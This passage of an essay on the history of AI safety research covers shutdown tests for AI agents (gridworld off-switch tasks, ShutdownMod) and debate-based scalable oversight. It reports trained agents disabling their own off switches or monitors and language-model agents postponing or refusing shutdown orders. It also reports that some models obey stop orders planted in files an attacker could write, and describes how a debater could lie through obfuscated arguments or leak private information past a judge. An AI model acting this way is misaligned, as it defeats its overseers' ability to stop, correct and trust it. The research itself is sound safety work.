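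Most of the paper's users came later, and by then someone else might well have stated the problem. Mendel's case raised the same difficulty, although this paper was never lost as his was. The contest also shows that an exact statement doesn't attract people by itself. Thornley's theorems appeared only after eight years, prize money and a deliberate search for newcomers. But once someone looked for newcomers, a philosopher with no laboratory could start from a ten-page paper and improve on it.

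Most of the paper's value probably lies in how well it states the problem. Nayebi was still using its five requirements eleven years after they were published, and the fourth, about successors, is easy to miss; the off-switch game omits it. If the field had started from that game instead, researchers might have spent years on uncertainty before asking what happens when the agent is wrong about what it is uncertain of. But if the complaint about a "myth" is correct, the paper may have discouraged people by making the problem look harder than it is.

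The precision of Thornley's theorem also let Thorstad object to a specific condition, one he thinks a decent agent would violate. Anyone who disagrees can now try to find out whether trained systems satisfy it.

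## Corrigibility: environments and code for testing shutdown

Theorems about shutdown apply to agents with known preferences, but nobody knows exactly what a trained system prefers. To find out whether it will stop when told to, researchers need an environment to run it in and a way to score its behavior. From 2017 they could use small artificial worlds, and by 2026 they could also use recordings of AI agents doing real programming work.

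### The off-switch task

In November 2017 the AI company DeepMind released nine small test environments as open-source code. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argued that shared datasets and environments had sped up other parts of machine learning, but that AI safety had no comprehensive suite of its own.

Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behavior to a numerical reward. It sees the contents of each cell and the reward it receives, but never the performance score, a second number that measures how well it does what the designers want.

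In the off-switch task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses a point for every step. The direct route passes through an interruption cell, which half the time holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption, but the agent has to make a detour to press it. The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task. The scores then work out as follows:

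| Route | Reward without interruption | Reward with interruption | Average reward | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 | 42 |
| By way of the button | 38 | cannot happen | 38 | 38 |

Because the performance score leaves out interrupted episodes, the direct route scores 4 points higher than the route that uses the button. The button route earns 67 more points of reward, so an agent that only maximizes reward will disable its own off switch. The designers can see this in the performance score.

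Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the task. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted in 2016 for algorithms of its type. Rainbow estimates what each move would be worth if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards, so an interruption doesn't make the corridor look worse. A2C learns from what actually happens to it, including interruptions. Rainbow's result depended on a small code change that made it learn from the move the interruption forced on it instead of the move it had chosen.

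Leike and colleagues called the performance score an imperfect approximation of Orseau and Armstrong's definition, since it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. The score also measures only the agent's behavior, not the reasons for it.

That second limit mattered when people tried the task on language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the boards as text, without explaining the goal or the rewards. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3, almost the maximum performance score. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. It entered the cell, and after the shutdown it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". A model that understood the cell might have looked for the button instead.

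### Training agents on similar boards

Thornley's favored response to his theorems was an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one. Nobody knew whether such an agent could learn anything useful, but this was easy to test in gridworlds. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used boards with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. They measured the agent's usefulness for the chosen length of run and its neutrality, which is how evenly it spreads its choices over the lengths.

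Their reward function gives the agent less reward for a run if it has already chosen runs of that length. As a simplified example, suppose a perfectly played run of either length earns 1, and each repetition of a length cuts the reward for that length by a tenth. An agent that takes the long run ten times in a row earns about 6.5 in total, while one that takes each length five times earns about 8.2. The agents in the experiment learned to be both useful and neutral.

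In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to more capable agents and to language models. They also tested the language models in a new situation, where a model could accept a loss to influence when it was shut down. According to the group's online summary of the paper, training cut the average probability of influencing the shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Before training, influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on 1 percent or fewer. The drop in the averages matters more for safety, because a model that still interferes three times in ten is unreliable.

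Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, changed the off-switch task itself in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, first released in October 2025). In the 2017 version, an agent can prevent an interruption but can't refuse one. Hudson's version makes these separate choices. The board has two interruption cells, and the designers have approved only one as a channel for shutdown orders. Each cell sends an order 90 percent of the time and has its own disabling button. The agent can also ignore an order from the approved cell. It should disable the unapproved cell, leave the approved one enabled, and obey its orders.

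Hudson's method lets the agent refuse orders at no cost, pays it for each action as if it had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. These invented figures show the effect:

| Action | Worth if the agent refuses orders | Payment for refusing | Payment for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Press the button first | 18 | 18 | 19 |

Pressing the button wastes steps on preventing an order that the agent could refuse without penalty. The agent has no reason to refuse either, because accepting earns the same reward plus the bonus. So it goes straight to the goal and accepts any order on the way.

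Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. Agents trained with the new method shut down on request in 89 percent of tests when both cells were active and in 92 percent when only the approved cell was, which is about as high as possible given how often orders arrived. The rate was below 10 percent under ordinary training and with either a small or a large reward for accepting. The most informative result was that agents with no way to refuse pressed the approved cell's disabling button in 62 percent of tests when both cells were active and in 80 percent when only the approved cell was. Without the extra cell and the option to refuse, Hudson could not have measured this shift from refusing orders to preventing them.

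Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the modified goal in a prompt. The rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73 percent with the ordinary goal to 1 percent with the modified one. But Hudson did not train the models on the modified goal, and a prompt is much easier to override than training.

### ShutdownMod

Gridworlds are very different from the work that AI agents do now. An agent may spend hours fixing a piece of software, and its operator may want to stop it at any point. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) presented a method for turning almost any record of such work into a shutdown test.

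Each test cuts off a recorded session, inserts a message ordering the agent to stop, and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the message's digital signature. The model's instructions identify the trusted operator's key before the order arrives, so the check can show whether that operator sent it. If the model tries to keep working instead, the software records the attempt but blocks the commands.

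The sessions came from three sources:

- SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software
- Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands
- SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents

Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of the three sources. They wrote six versions of the order, including a plain request to stop, a notice that someone had canceled the task, and a warning that the budget was nearly spent. They inserted each version at ten points in each session. With seven models, this makes 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 evaluations.

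Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The rates differed greatly between models. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 never resisted, while Qwen 3.8 27B resisted in 11.7 percent of cases.

In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the shutdown order. Some of this was confusion, since agents agreed to stop but used the command for postponing in nearly a fifth of the sessions' non-compliant responses. Other agents put the task first. One Kimi K3 agent confirmed an order on SWE-bench Verified and then postponed the shutdown because its finished fix was still "unsubmitted".

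Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any way to verify the order. The reported non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5 percent for Qwen, 29.1 percent for Kimi and 23.0 percent for Fable. However, the two sets of runs use different counting rules. In the main runs, an empty or garbled response counts as no decision, whereas in the runs without verification every response other than a stop counts as non-compliance. A fairer comparison uses the share of responses in which the agent did not stop, whatever the reason:

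| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Non-compliant, with verification | Did not stop, with verification | Did not stop, without verification | Stopped for an unauthorized order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
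| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Verification still helps six of the seven models on this basis, but it helps Qwen and Fable less than in the published comparison. On average, the models fail to stop about 10 percent of the time with verification and 17 percent without it. DeepSeek does much worse with verification, probably because it had trouble with the extra instructions. A fifth of its responses in those runs contained no usable decision.

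The last column comes from a test in which the agent should not have stopped. Biyani and colleagues hid a stop order in files and query results that the agent read during its task, as an attacker might. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen, the model most likely to ignore a genuine order, never did. A developer who measured only obedience to stop orders would have ranked Gemini near the top. With 32 cases per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 26 and 0 is too large to be due to chance.

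A signature check should in principle solve both problems, but the experiment doesn't show that it does, because the models that received hidden orders had no check and every order in the main runs was genuine. A model may also stop without using the check. GPT-5.6-Sol requested one in only about 7 percent of the main Terminal-Bench runs but stopped in almost all of them, so a forged order might well have stopped it too.

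The developer sessions also have the advantage of looking less like tests, which matters because models sometimes behave differently when they recognize one. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98, while the developer sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as a separate set of transcripts from real use.

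ShutdownMod doesn't measure whether an agent tries to prevent the shutdown order from being sent. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The 2017 task tests for this, although only on a toy board, so ShutdownMod doesn't replace it. Biyani and colleagues released their code, which others can apply to new benchmarks and session logs without designing new tasks.

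### Whether the tools could have come earlier

The off-switch task needed only a small board and a learning algorithm. A suitable algorithm had been available since at least 1992, but the problem had not yet been stated. Leike and colleagues cited Soares and colleagues, along with the off-switch game, for the idea that an agent might interfere with its own button. Orseau, who had worked out the theory of interruptions with Armstrong, was on the DeepMind team. The suite appeared about three years after MIRI released its paper and one year after Orseau and Armstrong's, so it seems to have depended on the formal work rather than on better technology.

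Once people had stated the problem, others began building similar tools. OpenAI's Gym, a general collection of training environments, already included a few simple safety tasks, some of them about interruption. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison tested their method for safe interruption on gridworlds they had made themselves. Someone else would probably have published a usable off-switch task within a year or so. A whole suite with a hidden score for every task might have taken longer, and Çağatan and Zhao still found that design useful nine years later. Hudson and Thornley's group built their own boards, so *AI Safety Gridworlds* probably helped them more as an example than as software.

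ShutdownMod, by contrast, required capable agents, because there were no long sessions to interrupt until models could do long tasks. Before that, researchers gave language models questionnaires about shutdown, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts. SWE-bench was available by 2024, so someone could have built a simpler version of ShutdownMod around then, if agents were already good enough to make it informative. Terminal-Bench 2 came out in late 2025, and SWE-chat came out in April 2026, about six months before ShutdownMod.

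The people who made these benchmarks and logs wanted to study programming, and would have made them whether or not anyone worked on corrigibility. Their work supplied the parts of ShutdownMod that took the most resources to produce, which makes a substitute easier to build and the likely delay shorter. Many researchers were also working in this area by 2026. Other experiments had already found models resisting shutdown, and clearer instructions reduced the effect. In May 2026 another pair of researchers released LURE, a method that replays realistic agent sessions and adds test questions to them, and Biyani and colleagues adapted part of it. Without Biyani and colleagues, a tool much like ShutdownMod would probably have appeared within a year, though perhaps without the signature check, its most distinctive feature.

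Thornley is also one of ShutdownMod's six authors, as is Christos Ziakas, who worked on both papers about neutrality. As with Orseau in 2017, someone who had worked on the theory went on to help build the test. Theorists therefore can't count on a separate group of engineers to build the tools. But ShutdownMod doesn't use Thornley's theorems, and a competent engineer who had never read them could have written its code.

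## Oversight: debate as a problem in complexity theory

A shutdown button helps only if somebody can tell the system is doing something wrong, which is hard when its work is too long or too specialized for the supervisor to check. AI researchers had noticed this problem by the mid-2010s, and three of them stated it mathematically in 2018. Cryptographers from outside AI safety began publishing on it in 2026.

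### How the problem got its name

From late 2014 Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, wrote blog posts about training AI systems on human approval. People have to understand an action to judge it, and Christiano asked how such training could keep working once the systems knew more than the people judging them. In June 2016 he and five others, including Dario Amodei, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of research problems that gave scalable oversight its name. Their example of the problem was a robot that cleans offices. Its owner could judge the cleaning well by inspecting the office for hours, but wouldn't have time to do that for every training run, so the robot would learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

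The 2016 paper suggested studying the problem by training a system that sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes. This setup is fairly precise, but it covers only tasks that the supervisor could judge correctly given enough time. Some tasks, like a thousand-page proof in unfamiliar mathematics, are too hard for the supervisor to judge in any amount of time. Nobody had yet defined how weak the supervisor could be, how strong the system could be, or what help the supervisor could get.

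### A limited judge and two debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) supplied those definitions. It proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. If one system recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali, the first can object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second can reply that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice.

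Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds for human judges, but they could work out what would happen if both debaters played perfectly. They used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with any program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

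| Statements before the judge decides | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | those the judge can answer alone | P |
| one | those with an answer the judge can check | NP |
| two | those where some answer survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | those that a computer can answer with polynomial memory | PSPACE |

A longer debate corresponds to a longer chain of alternatives, in which Alice can make some statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with her. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written this way, so the proof takes only a few lines. PSPACE is a very large class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps as long as they need little memory.

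Suppose, for example, that a company's accounts contain 1,024 transactions, and Alice and Bob agree on the opening balance but not on the closing one. Alice states the balance after transaction 512. If Bob accepts her figure, the dispute is in the second half, and if he rejects it, the dispute is in the first. They keep halving the disputed stretch until, after ten rounds, a single transaction remains, which the judge checks. If Alice lied about the closing balance, Bob can always choose a half that contains a mistake. If she told the truth, Bob ends up disputing a correct transaction. A million transactions would take only twenty rounds, and the judge would still check one.

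Complexity theory makes debate a fully formal problem. Given a proposed set of rules, people can prove on which questions the honest side always wins, and a single winning lie shows that the rules fail. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since people aren't polynomial-time programs and trained systems don't play perfectly.

Little of the mathematics was new. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of arguments between all-powerful provers back to 1981, and by 2013 other researchers had used competing provers to check the work of untrusted servers. The new step was to treat the limited judge as a human supervisor and the provers as trained AI systems. This was easy for someone who knew complexity theory and worried about supervising AI, but very few people did both in 2018.

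### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could lie about a pixel's value, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

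| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change digits | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns show how often the honest debater won. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the scoring was generous to the liar, because the honest debater had to beat all nine wrong digits to win an image. Commitment still helped the honest debater a lot, because a liar who can change digits can adapt the lie to the pixels already showing.

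The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows how strong play affects a weak judge but not whether training would produce such play. The evidence they revealed also consisted of pixels, which can't be false the way sentences can. Irving and colleagues built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found informally that lying was extremely difficult. They left proper experiments with language for later.

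Others used this statement of the problem fairly soon. In 2019, Vojtěch Kovařík showed how to train an image classifier by debate, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* modeled debate mathematically as a game.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many of them on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the organizers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so a liar must settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction.

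No rule stopped the problem that Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, though nobody is known to have factored it. A liar claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge would see through this example because factoring is famously hard, but they could construct less obvious arguments of the same kind for every physics question they were studying.

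Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. A judge who checks a hundred steps at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the mistake. A correct argument of the same length looks almost identical, because a dishonest debater can claim that it surely contains a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written out some thirty claims before they were halfway through. Their largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, which few judges can reliably tell apart.

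Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debates could fail in this way. The 2020 experiments showed that they do, and that people can cause the failure on purpose in ordinary language. In Merton's terms, Barnes and Christiano established the phenomenon. Running the debates required no new theorem, but it took a web interface, paid participants and a good deal of patience.

The PSPACE theorem was still correct, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the mistake. Bob can find the false balance only if he has worked out the balances himself. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can trust a large argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Both conditions appear again in later theorems.

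### Protocols for debaters with limited power

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters as well as the judge have limited computing power. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob, who can repeat all her work, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge consults a person about that step alone.

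Human answers vary, so one version has Alice state the probability of a yes at each step. The protocol then relies on the assumption that small changes in those probabilities change the result of the whole computation by at most *K* times as much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version with its constants. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with *K* = 1 the formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100, or about 20 million answers. The theorem is clearly not a practical procedure, although constants in proofs like this are usually far larger than necessary.

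The more serious burden falls on Alice. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long for the system to write. To defend a change to a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works. Debaters would much rather examine only the disputed part, but that brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

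Prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, deals with these by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins. A dishonest Alice therefore gains nothing from hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, because she also can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using effort comparable to hers.

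An honest Alice needs an argument that is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion. If her claim requires all of a hundred independent subclaims to be true, and Bob gives each a 99 percent probability, her claim gets only 37 percent, even if every subclaim is true. If it requires only sixty of the hundred, his doubts hardly matter. Some correct arguments will therefore lose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol returns no answer when stability fails.

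The main theorem in the first version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others) instead of the probability of each subclaim separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found the error, fixed it, and became co-authors of the 2026 revision. People outside the original team could find and repair this specific mistake because the theorem was stated exactly.

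Two other university theorists, Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy, joined Irving's group for a paper in February 2026. Szegedy had helped to prove the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading only a few bits of them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation of 1,024 elementary operations and Bob points to a wrong one, the judge reads ten bits to learn which one he means and three more to check it. With a billion operations, the total is only 33. The group proved that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

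The paper also gives even theorists with no interest in AI a reason to study debate. Proving that a problem whose solutions are easy to check requires slightly more bits than this would improve on the best known lower bounds for circuit size, where progress has been slow for decades.

### Why human judgment needs special proofs

Ordinary computations don't need a second debater. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a limited verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. His method turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right results when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also put in other numbers. A prover who lied about the whole computation will almost certainly give a wrong value at a randomly chosen number.

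Human judgment gives no answer when a fact is set to a number other than 0 (false) or 1 (true). A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is misleading, but not what the verdict would be if one of the facts were 17. Complexity theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. A proof relativizes if it still holds when everyone can consult any such oracle. Shamir's proof doesn't relativize, but the proof of the debate theorem does, because the players only make statements and the judge can consult the oracle before deciding.

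In June 2025 Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), turned this into a requirement. To be relevant to AI safety, they wrote, "an interactive proof result must relativize". They offered this as a rule of thumb and proved nothing new, but they explained to specialists in interactive proofs why the field's best-known theorems didn't already solve the problem and what a new one would have to do.

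### Proofs without a truthful debater

In July, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) took up this requirement in *How to Avoid Debate*. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, had worked for years on how a weak computer can check the work of a strong one. The three objected that debate needs two equally able AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and that nobody can count on having such a pair. They asked whether a single untrusted system could prove its answers in a way that relativizes.

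Other cryptographers had recently proved that this isn't possible for every computation. If the result depends on all of ten thousand human answers, a verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore studied robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. They considered this a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could overturn isn't worth much.

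In one of their protocols, the AI system carries out the computation and commits to a list of every question and answer. A cryptographic seal makes it infeasible to change the list afterwards. The system then proves by a standard method that these answers lead to the claimed result, and the verifier picks entries at random and asks the real oracle those questions. If the computation tolerates 5 percent wrong answers, a false result requires more than 5 percent of the list to be wrong, and forty checks will all miss the wrong entries at most 13 percent of the time. Two hundred checks will all miss them less than once in 28,000 times, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million.

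In a separate protocol, Chen and colleagues assumed that the oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial, in which case a single question is enough. They suggest applying it to databases, since a standard transformation gives databases this form, but no such transformation exists for human judgment.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues made oversight more efficient by using the fact that people who run an AI model can save its state and restore it later. A verifier can ask the model a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The model has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. The 2020 cross-examination rule used saved copies in much the same way, to stop debaters from changing their story.

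The main theorem covers every robust computation whose questions to the oracle are short. The verifier reads a description of the computation once, in advance. After that, apart from logarithmic factors, its work on each case depends on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is, but not on the computation's length. The honest model's work is roughly proportional to that length. A cheating model succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power, and ten repetitions reduce that to about one in 59,000. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

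The method needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage partly because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is putting under more scrutiny.

Their experiment reused the MNIST judge from 2018 as the oracle. The computation took a majority vote over the judge's verdicts on many random sets of six pixels from one image.

| Verdicts in the vote | Verdicts the verifier requests | Verifier's time, compared with taking the vote | Model's time, compared with taking the vote |
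|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

In the largest vote, the verifier requested 840,000 times fewer verdicts than the full computation. It began to save time in votes with about seven million verdicts. The programs looked up verdicts calculated in advance, so each took almost no time. If every verdict required a person, the verifier would save time in much smaller votes. In a second experiment, on an ordinary computation without an oracle, rewinding made the prover about twice as fast as the prover in Flock, one of the fastest existing proof systems.

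These figures measure the resources the protocol uses, not its usefulness. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could poll about eighty random verdicts itself and would not need the model. They also chose images for which the vote was already robust, and did not count the work of restoring a model's state. Nobody has yet shown that a realistic oversight task is robust enough, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question.

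### What a correct verdict leaves out

All of this work aims at a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, object that a debater can reach that verdict in many ways and may choose among them for its own reasons. It can decide which true statements to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

They demonstrate this with doubly-efficient debate. The judge overrules Alice only if one of her probabilities is wrong by more than a small tolerance, about 0.17 percentage points when *K* = 1. Suppose the debate is about whether a loan application is complete, and Alice also knows whether the applicant is ill. She could report every probability slightly too high if he is ill and slightly too low if he isn't. Each report reveals almost nothing, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long enough debate could reveal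 whether he is ill without Alice saying anything the judge would reject. Holland and colleagues propose checking over several rounds whether her errors consistently lean the same way. This limits the signals she can send but gives the judge more work.

The demonstration is weaker than the objection. It measures how much information a transcript contains, not whether a judge notices that information or changes his mind because of it. The theorem also doesn't cover the more troubling possibility that an AI system persuades people of something false or harmful by carefully selecting truths. Still, the objection is correct that the 2018 problem did not include this requirement. The omission is a good example of Wehling's point that specifying one gap in knowledge leaves others unspecified.

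The formal models also assume that consulting people about every step would give a safe answer if it were feasible. Irving himself has named systematic human error as a weak point, and the theorems hold only if people don't make too many mistakes in unknown places. Chen and colleagues add that their verifier needs a description of the computation, so their protocols don't apply to tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps. Much of what a large model learns from data may be like this. Christiano later used a worst-case method instead of debate to approach such knowledge.

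### Why outsiders arrived when they did

The cryptographers' first paper came eight years after the original, but missing tools had little to do with the delay. The sealed list and the standard proof method in the forty-check protocol both date from around 1990. Cryptographers could have proved something similar in 2018 if anyone had asked them the right question. The rewinding paper's fast prover, however, uses coding techniques from the previous year or two.

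The 2018 statement was necessary, since both groups start from it and one reused its judge, but it wasn't sufficient. A few other theorists wrote about debate in those years, and experimenters tried it with human and AI judges. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues name only two earlier papers as the main theoretical work on designing debate protocols, and Irving was an author of both.

The influence of the 2025 requirement is much easier to trace. Both groups of cryptographers quote it near the beginning of their papers, and Chen and colleagues phrase their research question in its terms. Their reference list gives 26 June 2025 as the access date for Irving and Marshall's post, which appeared that month. If the date is right, they read the post about a year before they published.

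The requirement's influence is hard to separate from that of money, because the post also invited academics to apply for grants of up to £200,000. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, supported both papers. UK AISI's list of open problems for the project includes whether techniques from proofs with several provers could improve debate, and the rewinding method is closely related to such proofs. The requirement, the problem list and the grants all came from AISI, where Irving worked at the time.

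The growth of AI would probably have attracted some cryptographers anyway. In 2024 Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, and three colleagues trained models to prove their own answers correct. But they focused on computations that already had interactive proofs, which excludes most questions that depend on human judgment. This suggests that progress in AI and the available money helped bring theorists into the field, while the requirement led them to the part of the problem their existing methods didn't cover.

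The requirement is also the contribution whose absence would probably have mattered most in the short run. Complexity theorists already knew the idea behind it, and explaining it took a few pages. But the explanation had to come from someone who knew why Shamir's theorem fails for human judges and cared enough about supervising AI to tell cryptographers. Irving had been in that position since 2018, but said he had never written the argument down cleanly before.

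## Oversight: question sets for judges who know less than the model

The theorems about debate can't establish whether a real person who knows less than the debaters will believe the right one. Irving and colleagues said so in 2018, but for several years it was hard to see how to test this. The experimenter has to know the right answer to score the judge, the judge must be unable to work it out alone, and the debaters must know more than the judge. Few questions meet all three conditions. An arithmetic problem is too easy for the judge, and nobody can yet score a debate about whether an untested drug will work.

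One way around this is to hide information from the judge, as the 2018 experiment did by hiding most of a digit's pixels. Another is to find judges who lack knowledge that other people have.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed experiments of the second kind. She called the design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They may not consult clinicians or the medical literature.

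If AI systems come to know more than any human, everyone will be in the non-experts' position. If the non-experts keep succeeding on the first attempt, on many tasks, that is some reason to trust their method where no expert exists to check it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the proposal, a simplified version run at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from two existing sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions in many subjects. QuALITY contains questions about long texts, and participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

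| Percentage of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, even though the model often made mistakes. Participants learned to ask it for separate facts, to restart the conversation and ask again, and to distrust its arithmetic. They also became too confident. When the weighted vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

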